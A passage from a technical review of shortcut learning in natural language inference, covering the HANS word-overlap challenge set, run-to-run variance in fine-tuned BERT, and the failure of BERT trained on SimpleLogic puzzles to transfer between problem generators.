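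Proebsting and Poliak point out that the comparison is not entirely even. SNLI's large pool of writers could ask questions and were asked not to reuse sentences, while each language model answered the same prompt afresh every time. A varied prompt or a filter might remove much of the repetition. Proebsting and Poliak also did not test whether an NLI model trained on complete machine-written pairs would rely on these clues, so the limit on hypothesis-only scores applies here too.

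*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) argues that large language models also pick up surface cues of this kind. One cue it lists is a hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise, which inclines a model towards entailment, as length did in SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* proposes countering such cues by using a language model to write examples in which a marker word appears with a different label.

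*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a hypothesis-only test as a routine check. Two versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. This conclusion follows only if the models had first trained on the dataset's labelled hypotheses, as the 2018 classifiers had on SNLI's. A model that has only been prompted has had no chance to learn which words go with which label in a new dataset. It may answer "neutral" to nearly everything and so score below chance whether or not the artefacts are there.

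## The word-overlap shortcut in sentence inference

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is also a clue to the label, and hypothesis-only tests cannot detect it. When every word of a MultiNLI hypothesis appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment, so a model could do well on such pairs by comparing vocabulary, without working out who did what to whom. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that such a model must fail. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but misclassified most of the HANS examples with misleading overlap, and in some categories all of them.

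### Three nested heuristics

HANS targets three rules, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. Each of the last two rules is a special case of the one before, because a complete phrase or clause is an unbroken run of words, and any such run is built from the premise's words.

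| Heuristic | A case where it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
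| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

A program generated the sentences from templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]". Each of the three heuristics gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. Each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000. The sets for the three heuristics do not overlap, so a hypothesis in the lexical overlap set is never an unbroken run of words from its premise.

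Templates also let McCoy and colleagues rule out some other explanations for a model's answers. A model could reject the inference from "The student read the book" to "The book read the student" because books do not read, so they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if it was trained only on examples of "believed" with a person as its object. For such pairs, they therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction the pair requires.

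HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. If the judge helped the actor, people may disagree about whether "The actor helped the judge" is false or merely left open, so an answer of either "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" gets exactly 50% overall. A model that guesses at random among the three original labels also gets 50% on average, since it is right on a third of the entailed pairs and two thirds of the others. Accuracy on the half of the set where the heuristics fail is therefore more informative than the overall score.

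### Four models and two groups of people

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: the Decomposable Attention model (DA), which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; SPINN, which combines them along a parse tree supplied with the sentence; and the smaller BERT. All four scored at least 93% in every category where the heuristics work. The three right-hand columns show their accuracy where the heuristics fail.

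| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Tossing a coin would have given 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models were answering "entailment" consistently, as the heuristics would.

BERT's 16% score on lexical overlap is an average of very uneven results. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where, for example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on misleading passives and on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Its results on the constituent cases were also uneven. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT about half the time rejected the conclusion that the doctor resigned, but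 it never rejected the conclusion that the lawyer danced.

HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. Some HANS sentences mislead readers at first, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which does not mean that the actors presented the doctors. The 76% may overstate crowd workers' accuracy, because McCoy and colleagues kept only the 95 workers who answered ten simple control questions correctly and dropped 105 others.

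The workers, however, scored about the same on both halves of the test, with 75% where the right answer was entailment and 77% where it was not. BERT averaged 97% and 12%. Relying on shared words would produce this imbalance, and the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain it because the workers did not show it.

### What MultiNLI teaches about overlap

To see why a model might adopt the rule, McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training examples that support or contradict it. They found 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The label is entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in the other 261, which make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples. The subsequence heuristic has 72 counterexamples and the constituent heuristic has 58.

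In 133 of the 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, and keeping the overlap rule for everything else. The other 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", require attention to structure.

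Researchers usually test models on MultiNLI's matched development set, which has 9,815 labelled pairs. At the training set's rate, six or seven of them would contradict the overlap heuristic. A model that followed the heuristic on every full-overlap pair and labelled all the others correctly would therefore lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

Counterexamples are probably scarce because crowd workers tend to write entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. Rearranging the same words into a sentence that does not follow takes more ingenuity. McCoy and colleagues expect any dataset collected like MultiNLI to have the same shortage. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, later counted 727 full-overlap counterexamples instead of 261, perhaps because they matched words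 differently. Even the higher count is under 0.2% of the training set.

### Data or architecture

The evidence mostly suggests that BERT fails on HANS because its training did not require it to use the relevant grammar, rather than because it cannot represent that grammar. McCoy and colleagues note that the same pre-trained BERT had done well in tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a sentence's subject from its object. Yet it scored 0% on pairs of sentences that differed only in having the subject and object swapped. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which is tiny compared with BERT's pre-training text, had erased that ability.

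Architecture still has some effect. SPINN, which is built around parse trees, did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases after training on the same data. MultiNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the heuristics, and the parse-tree design made SPINN better able to use it.

McCoy and colleagues then trained the same models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, none of which appeared in the test. BERT scored 100%, after rounding, in all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA reached only 26% on the misleading lexical overlap cases. It does not use word order, so no amount of data could teach it to distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge".

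BERT might score perfectly on templates from the training set by memorising them. To test this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time withholding six of the thirty categories and testing on those. Some of what BERT learned carried over to the withheld categories. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100% even when the training set contained none, and its accuracy on pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors" rose from 8% to 84%.

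The added data caused new errors on passives. Before the repair, BERT was right on essentially every entailed passive, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". When the added data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell to 0%. It also scored 0% on non-entailed passives when the only passives added were entailed. In both cases it seems to have learned a new shortcut, giving any passive premise the label that the added passives had.

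The repair also helped on another research group's set of comparative sentences, which use different vocabulary from HANS and a construction it lacks. BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the short pairs where overlap misleads, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect the second gain was smaller because most HANS sentences are short.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, designed a sharper test of the two explanations. If BERT represents the grammar but fails to connect it with the task, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others. It should need many examples of each construction if it doesn't represent the grammar. They took hypotheses from MultiNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swapped subject and object to get "16 El Grecos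 contain this small collection". They then used the original as the premise and the swapped version as the hypothesis of a new pair, which they labeled neutral. Unlike inoculation by fine-tuning, which trains on a sample of the challenge set itself, this method used none of the HANS vocabulary or templates.

Adding 1,215 such pairs, about 0.3% of the training set, raised accuracy on the misleading lexical overlap cases from 28% to 73% and left MultiNLI accuracy at 84%. On subject-object swaps, accuracy reached 53% with 101 pairs and 100% with 405. BERT also improved on constructions that the new data did not contain, rising from 41% to 89% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". Adding shuffled sentences with random labels produced no similar improvement, so the gain did not come from BERT learning in general that word overlap is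 unreliable. However, accuracy fell on pairs where overlap points to the right answer.

Passives were again the exception. BERT got only 13% of the misleading passives right after training on the swapped sentences, and 1% after training on passives made from MultiNLI sentences. Min and colleagues suggest that pre-training may not have given BERT a good enough representation of the passive. For the other lexical overlap constructions, the results fit much better with the view that BERT represents the grammar but fails to connect it to the inference task than with the view that it lacks the grammar.

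### One hundred runs of the same training

Min and colleagues started from 28% on the misleading lexical overlap cases, whereas the original HANS paper had reported 16% for the same model after the same training, a difference due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pre-trained parameters and training examples. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

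The 100 models made very similar predictions on MultiNLI. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the development examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526, some of which have doubtful labels. The models differed much more on HANS. Apart from the first row, the table covers only cases where the heuristics fail.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
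|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Lexical overlap, all five constructions | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| – conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The well-known 0% on subject-object swaps therefore came from a run at the bottom of the range, and the average run got about one swap in five right. The general finding still holds, because no run got far above 50% on misleading lexical overlap and every run failed badly on passives and the subsequence cases.

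The design of HANS may exaggerate the spread. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) argues that sets of this kind contain many near-identical examples, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a template has $n$ examples, each with variance $\sigma^2$ across runs, and the average correlation between two examples is $\rho$. The variance of a run's score on that template is

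$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

For the swaps, $n$ is 1,000 and the mean accuracy of 19% gives $\sigma^2 \approx 0.19 \times 0.81 \approx 0.15$. If answers were uncorrelated, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 17 points, which requires a correlation of only about 0.19. So 1,000 examples of one template carry much less information than 1,000 unrelated sentences. But answers would also be correlated if some runs had learned to use word order and others had not. The objection is therefore a good reason to report several runs, as its authors recommend, but it does little to justify dismissing the differences between them.

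Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found signs that the runs had settled on different rules. They took the parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two of the 100 models and tested the models that lie on the straight line between them:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The error on MultiNLI stayed low all along the line between two models that did well on misleading lexical overlap, and also between two models that did badly. Between a good model and a bad one, the error rose in the middle, like a ridge between two valleys. Training lowers the error step by step, so a run that has descended into one valley will not easily cross to the other.

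The larger group of models is sensitive to grammatical structure, while the smaller treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Models that do well on the constituent cases tend to belong to the smaller group, which does badly on the lexical-overlap cases. Juneja and colleagues also found that the two groups differ somewhat in MultiNLI accuracy, so the ordinary score partly reflects the difference between them.

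### Choosing a model by its test score

Engineers often fine-tune a model several times and keep the run with the best score on held-out data. This selects for good behaviour on HANS only to the extent that the two scores are related. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured this relationship using five copies of the larger BERT, pre-trained from different seeds and each fine-tuned 20 times on MultiNLI. The 100 models scored within one point of each other on the matched MultiNLI set. The rank correlation between MultiNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07 (95% confidence interval –0.14 to 0.27).

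With a correlation of 0.07, MultiNLI scores are almost useless for choosing a run that will do well on HANS. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the run with the best MultiNLI score out of 100 should be about 0.2 standard deviations above average on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen found a standard deviation of 12 points for misleading lexical overlap, so the expected gain in that category is about two points, while the runs differ by as much as 50.

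D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because nothing in the procedure favours the one an engineer would want. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the wrong rule fits the training data so well that any model with the best held-out score must follow it. All runs should then have the same defect. BERT's results on swaps and prepositional phrases vary too much between runs for that, so they look like underspecification. Its uniform failure on passives needs another explanation, such as the poor representation that Min and colleagues suspect.

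The pre-training seed also mattered, as models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy had more similar HANS scores than models from different copies. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a comparable effect in a test of gender bias in pronoun resolution, where most of the variation could only come from differences between pre-trained copies. A HANS score therefore applies to one trained model, and a claim about BERT in general requires several fine-tuning runs and preferably several pre-training runs.

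Picking the best seed can be pointless even for ordinary accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase dataset. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores averaged only 0.09 points higher than the other runs on the test set, so their validation advantage was almost entirely luck with particular examples. In a separate experiment with image classifiers, real differences between runs were small on pictures like those used in training, but their variance was at least six times larger on test sets of markedly different pictures. HANS differs from MultiNLI in a similar way, though Jordan did not test it and leaves the cause of the pattern open.

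The larger BERT has another problem that is easy to confuse with this one. On small datasets, some of its fine-tuning runs learn nothing, including 5 of Niven and Kao's 20 runs on the argument task. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) traced such failures to vanishing gradients, where the corrections passed back through the network become too small to change its lower layers. They largely fixed the problem by using smaller steps early in training and more passes through the data. The ordinary test is enough to detect these failed runs, but not runs that have learned the overlap shortcut.

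### Larger encoders and longer training

Later encoders did better on HANS without special treatment. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for up to 20 passes through MultiNLI, instead of the usual three or four. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, used four passes and their own training program. The table gives accuracy on all of HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%.

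| Encoder | Parameters | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 million | – | 52% |
| BERT, smaller version | 110 million | 62.5% | 69% |
| BERT, larger version | 340 million | 71.4% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 125 million | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 355 million | 77.1% | 82.1% |

Size helps only above a threshold, since the four BERT versions with 4 to 42 million parameters all scored between 50% and 53%. Other factors also matter, because ALBERT, an encoder that reuses the same parameters in every layer, reached 70.5% with 17 million. All of these models still relied on the shortcut to some extent. If the larger RoBERTa got nearly all the entailed pairs right, its overall score of 82% means it got about 64% of the pairs where overlap misleads right.

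Longer training helps because it gives the model time to learn from the rare counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found that non-entailed pairs with high overlap took much longer to learn than the average training example. In their experiments, the smaller BERT's MultiNLI accuracy stopped rising after about three passes, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MultiNLI accuracy levels off therefore ends training before the model has learned much from these pairs.

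To test whether these examples caused the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed training pairs, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models fell to about 50% on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did little harm. Pre-training had evidently made the encoders better at learning from a few counterexamples, but had not taught them the right rule in advance. The results by type are consistent with this, since 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical overlap type, and the smaller BERT scored 75.8% on that part of HANS but only 52.7% on the subsequence part.

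More training does not help every model, however. On Quora Question Pairs, Juneja and colleagues found that with more training, models near the boundary between the two groups could drift towards the better group, while those deep inside the worse group moved further into it.

Scores from different papers should be compared with caution. Bhargava and colleagues got 54% for the smaller BERT with a standard training program and 69% with their own, without changing the model's design. Published results for the same encoder had ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. If a new method scores ten points above another paper's baseline, the gain may come from differences in the training program.

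*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) gives BERT extra training on examples that a simple word-based model failed to learn or kept forgetting. This method requires no prior knowledge of the shortcut. The smaller BERT reached 70.5% on HANS but did slightly worse on MultiNLI. As a control, extra training on the same number of random examples changed almost nothing. Bhargava and colleagues had less success with three changes to the model or its training. Encoding the two sentences separately left HANS accuracy near 50%, as did subtracting the features of a simpler model. Training small added modules in place of BERT's own parameters worked better, but not as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

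BERT still learns the shortcut when fine-tuned on MultiNLI in the usual way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the smaller version of BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on examples with misleading lexical overlap. Its proposed method searches a dataset for possible shortcuts, checks them statistically and then trains against them with a product of experts. This raised accuracy on misleading overlap from 9.5% to 54.3%, compared with about 40% when the search covered only single words. But the 54.3% is a mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and the 40% comes from a single run, so the advantage over the simpler search could be another effect of the random seed.

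*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies HANS to a larger generative model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to test whether training on examples written by a copy of the model makes the overlap shortcut worse. The model has an added output layer and is fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so it starts from the same few counterexamples as BERT. Prompting a current model with two sentences skips this fine-tuning, so the scarcity of counterexamples in MultiNLI predicts little about its answer. A high HANS score from a prompted model would need to be checked with new sentences, because the HANS examples and templates have been public since 2019 and may be in its pre-training text.

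## Near-perfect scores on logic problems that do not transfer

BERT may fail on HANS because of flaws in MultiNLI, which has very few counterexamples to the overlap rule and many sentences that are ambiguous or assume background knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, removed these possible causes by using logic puzzles that a program writes in fixed phrases. The puzzles require no outside knowledge, and a short procedure solves them without error. BERT scored above 95% at every level of difficulty on new puzzles from the generator that had produced its training data. On puzzles from a second generator, its accuracy at the hardest level fell to 57%.

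### Facts, rules and a query

Each problem in the SimpleLogic collection is about someone called Alice. It has a list of facts ("Alice is tender"), a list of if-then rules ("If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect") and a query ("Alice is dull?"). The label is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the label. Each problem has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and no rule has more than three conditions.

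One published example has 66 rules. Its facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and its query is whether she is dull. Six of the rules are enough to show how to solve it:

- If shiny, then tame.
- If tender, then hypocritical.
- If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect.
- If tame, then friendly.
- If friendly, then dull.
- If lonely and plain, then inquisitive.

The procedure, forward chaining, repeatedly applies every rule whose conditions already hold. The first round adds "tame" and "hypocritical" to the facts. The second adds "friendly" and "perfect", and the third adds "dull", so the query is true and has a depth of three. In this short version, the query "inquisitive" would be false, because nothing establishes that Alice is plain and a fourth round adds nothing. Depths in SimpleLogic run from zero, where the query is a fact, to six. For a false query, the depth reflects how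 far back a search for a proof must go before it fails.

### An exact solver with BERT's architecture

Zhang and colleagues set the parameters of a BERT-sized network by hand so that it performs forward chaining. This rules out the possibility that BERT fails because its architecture cannot carry out the procedure.

The first layer stores each rule as a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the adjective and a number for whether the network has established it. Every later layer performs one round. Its attention step looks, for each condition, for a conclusion with the same code, and copies its truth value. The result $v$ is between 0.8 and 1 if the condition holds and between 0 and 0.2 if it does not. The layer then computes the truth value $r$ of the rule's conclusion:

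$$r = 10\,\big[\max(0,\, v_1+v_2+v_3-2.3) - \max(0,\, v_1+v_2+v_3-2.4)\big]$$

If all three conditions hold, the sum is at least 2.4 and $r$ is 1. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 2.2 and $r$ is 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get filler conditions that always hold.

A network of $n$ layers can handle up to $n-2$ rounds, so the 12-layer BERT can handle ten, and SimpleLogic needs only six. Zhang and colleagues programmed this network, and it solved every problem.

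This proves that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, because it can settle on any other rule that fits the examples equally well. Training can even undo an exact solution. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a transformer began with parameters that solved a logic task perfectly, and further training on the same task made it inexact. They attribute this to the usual measure of training error, under which training keeps changing the parameters even after every answer is right.

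### Two generators for the same problems

Sampling SimpleLogic problems uniformly would give a poor dataset, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators. The rule-priority generator chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills them in at random, and finds the label by forward chaining. The label-priority generator first decides which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either generator can produce any problem in the space, but with different probabilities.

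They produced 560,000 problems with each generator (80,000 at each depth) and trained the smaller BERT on one set, the other, or both. The last row of the table is for a modified label-priority generator that tends to give a query more alternative proofs.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
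| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem restored the high score on both, but a small change to one generator brought the failure back.

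The label-priority model's accuracy on rule-priority problems rises from 53% to 69% as the problems get deeper, probably because of the label balance. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) reports that about 65% of rule-priority problems are true at depth 2, while 60% are false at depth 4 and 76% are false at depth 6. Always giving the more common answer would have matched or beaten BERT at all three depths.

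Enström and colleagues also repeated the experiment. Averaged over depths, their rule-priority BERT scored 98.5% on the kind of problem it was trained on and 84.7% on the other kind, while the label-priority BERT scored 98.6% and 75.0%. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) found a related failure with sentences such as "All p are q". RoBERTa models trained on specially constructed problems with chains of up to six steps did just as well on chains of up to ten, but poorly on randomly generated problems. Some of that drop was to be expected, since the constructed problems lacked some patterns that appear in the random ones.

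### The number of rules as a clue

Zhang and colleagues call a property of a problem a statistical feature if it correlates strongly with the label. Their main example is the number of rules. In the rule-priority set, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Adding a rule can create new proofs without invalidating any existing ones, so a random query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules, unless someone designs the data to prevent this.

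The number of rules in a problem is an artefact by the definition used for NLI, but its correlation with the label comes from logic itself. A program wrote the problems and an exact procedure labelled them, so carelessness did not cause the correlation. In SNLI, by contrast, different instructions might have stopped crowd workers from writing "nobody" in so many contradictions. The strength of the correlation depends on the program, so a model that has learned how much weight to give the number of rules in one set will misjudge problems from another.

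To remove the correlation, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until true and false were equally common for each number of rules. They also kept the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset unchanged, which made the operation expensive. If a share $p$ of the problems with a certain feature are true, and $p$ is above one half, balancing keeps all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. The generator must then produce

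$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

problems for each one kept. At 80 rules, $k$ is about 7. Balancing all problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the set, took 5.6 million generated problems. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about 56 million.

At depth 6, BERT trained on ordinary rule-priority problems scored 95.5% on the ordinary test and 88.3% on the balanced one. Zhang and colleagues attribute all of this 7.2-point loss to reliance on the number of rules. But BERT trained on balanced problems also lost 2.6 points between the two tests (97.0% to 94.4%), although it had little reason to rely on the number of rules. The balanced problems are probably somewhat harder, so that reliance probably explains only about 4.6 points of the loss. Enström and colleagues found similar losses of 6.8 and 2.8 points, so the pattern is unlikely to be due only to differences between fine-tuning runs.

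Balancing also raised accuracy on label-priority problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. That is a real improvement, but most of the failure remained, so BERT must have been using other features too. The number of facts is one, and the average length of a rule is another, since a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Combining features makes the label easier to predict and balancing more costly:

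| Rule-priority problems with | Share true | Generated per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | at least 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length near 2.7 | 97.5% | at least 20 |
| 15 facts, that rule length and 58 rules | 99.1% | at least 55.6 |

This is the effort needed to balance single combinations of features, and nobody can list all the features a network might use. Balancing every feature is impossible even in principle, because the correct answer is itself a feature of the problem.

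### Whether BERT learned to reason

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the failed transfer that BERT "has not learned to reason". The failure does show that BERT did not learn forward chaining or anything equivalent to it, because forward chaining gives the right answer whichever generator wrote the problem, while BERT's accuracy depends heavily on the generator. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that for a rule without exceptions, such as addition, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule at all.

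The "at all" does not follow, because a model can learn part of a procedure, like a pupil who adds correctly but sometimes loses a carry in long sums. BERT may have learned to chain a few rules and to guess from statistical features when a problem needed more. The rule-priority model's results on label-priority problems fit this explanation. It scored over 99% up to depth 2, which it could not have done by counting rules, and 96.0% at depth 3. Its scores then fell to 90.4%, 75.0% and 57.3% at depths 4, 5 and 6.

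On rule-priority problems, the label-priority model's accuracy was only 66.9% at depth 1, where a single step is enough. It could not reliably apply one rule in an unfamiliar mixture of problems. "Partial reasoning" is therefore a poor description of this model, though it is plausible for the other one, even though they had the same architecture and both scored at least 95% on their own tests.

The problem space contains about $10^{360}$ problems, according to *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, a talk by one of the study's co-authors (Van den Broeck, 2023). The training set "covers the whole problem space" only in the sense that each problem had some chance of appearing among the 560,000, which also makes it less surprising that training did not produce the exact rule.

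György and colleagues prove that such coverage guarantees little. If two candidate rules disagree on a fraction $e$ of the training distribution, any learning method given fewer than $1/(2e)$ random examples will fail to identify at least one of them with a probability of at least one quarter, because it may never see an example on which they differ. For example, on random 20-digit binary numbers, the rules "the left number is larger than the right" and "the left number is at least as large as the right" disagree only when the numbers are equal. This happens about once in a million pairs, so even 500,000 examples are too few to tell the rules apart reliably.

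### Written steps and larger models

In his 2023 talk, Van den Broeck also said that bigger transformers would not solve the problem, because the model was "already 99% accurate". A larger model trained on the same labels would have few errors left to learn from. Changing what the model has to produce has been more effective.

Enström and colleagues trained BART, a model of similar size to BERT that can write text, in two ways. One version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. The other wrote only the next rule to apply, and an ordinary program updated the list of facts and prompted the model for the next one.

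| Model's output | Rule to rule | Rule to label | Label to label | Label to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false (BERT) | 98.5% | 84.7% | 98.6% | 75.0% |
| Whole proof (BART) | 84.5% | 75.2% | 93.9% | 80.6% |
| One step at a time (BART and a program) | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.87% |

In the column headings, "rule to label" means training on rule-priority problems and testing on label-priority ones. Working one step at a time almost eliminated the transfer failure, but writing whole proofs did not. Some of the few remaining errors came from pre-training. In one, the model was supposed to prove that Alice was "cute" but stopped after proving that she was "adorable".

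A model can also succeed without a separate program. György and colleagues trained a decoder on rule-priority problems with written steps, and it scored 100% on new rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones. Without the steps, it did much worse on both. In their format, the model writes out the full list of known facts after each step, so it can find the next rule by matching conditions against text it has already written. This may explain why their written steps worked when BART's whole proofs did not, though Enström and colleagues suggest that their own step-by-step version also benefited from having more training examples.

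Too little training might also explain the whole-proof result. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions, found that performance on other kinds of tasks could dip and then recover as training continued. It also found that stronger models learned transferable procedures, while weaker ones imitated the length and style of the solutions. BART had only one pass through the data, but Enström and colleagues report that further passes did not help.

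Supplying the steps may not always be necessary. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on its final answers, generalised to longer chain problems after training only on those that needed at most four steps. The architecture also matters. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) restricted which parts of the input a transformer could attend to, which was often enough for near-perfect results on unseen cases of true-or-false logic tasks. The unrestricted architecture could already represent a correct solution to problems like SimpleLogic's, so both results concern which solution training finds.

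Training a model on problems with written steps does not guarantee that it can apply the procedure to new words. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained a small decoder on similar problems with written steps, then replaced the adjectives with tokens that had never appeared in training. The standard model failed because it had learned never to write those tokens, and because training had pushed their vectors so close together that it could hardly tell them apart. Adding a mechanism for copying tokens from the input, using a more varied vocabulary, and freezing or regularly resetting the token vectors fixed most of the problem.

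In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on problems of this type without fine-tuning. They used one test set with ordinary adjectives and another with random strings such as "a#d}", both with depths of up to 11. They also fine-tuned the smaller BERT on 40,000 problems with depths of up to 7.

| Model | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
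| BERT, fine-tuned | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

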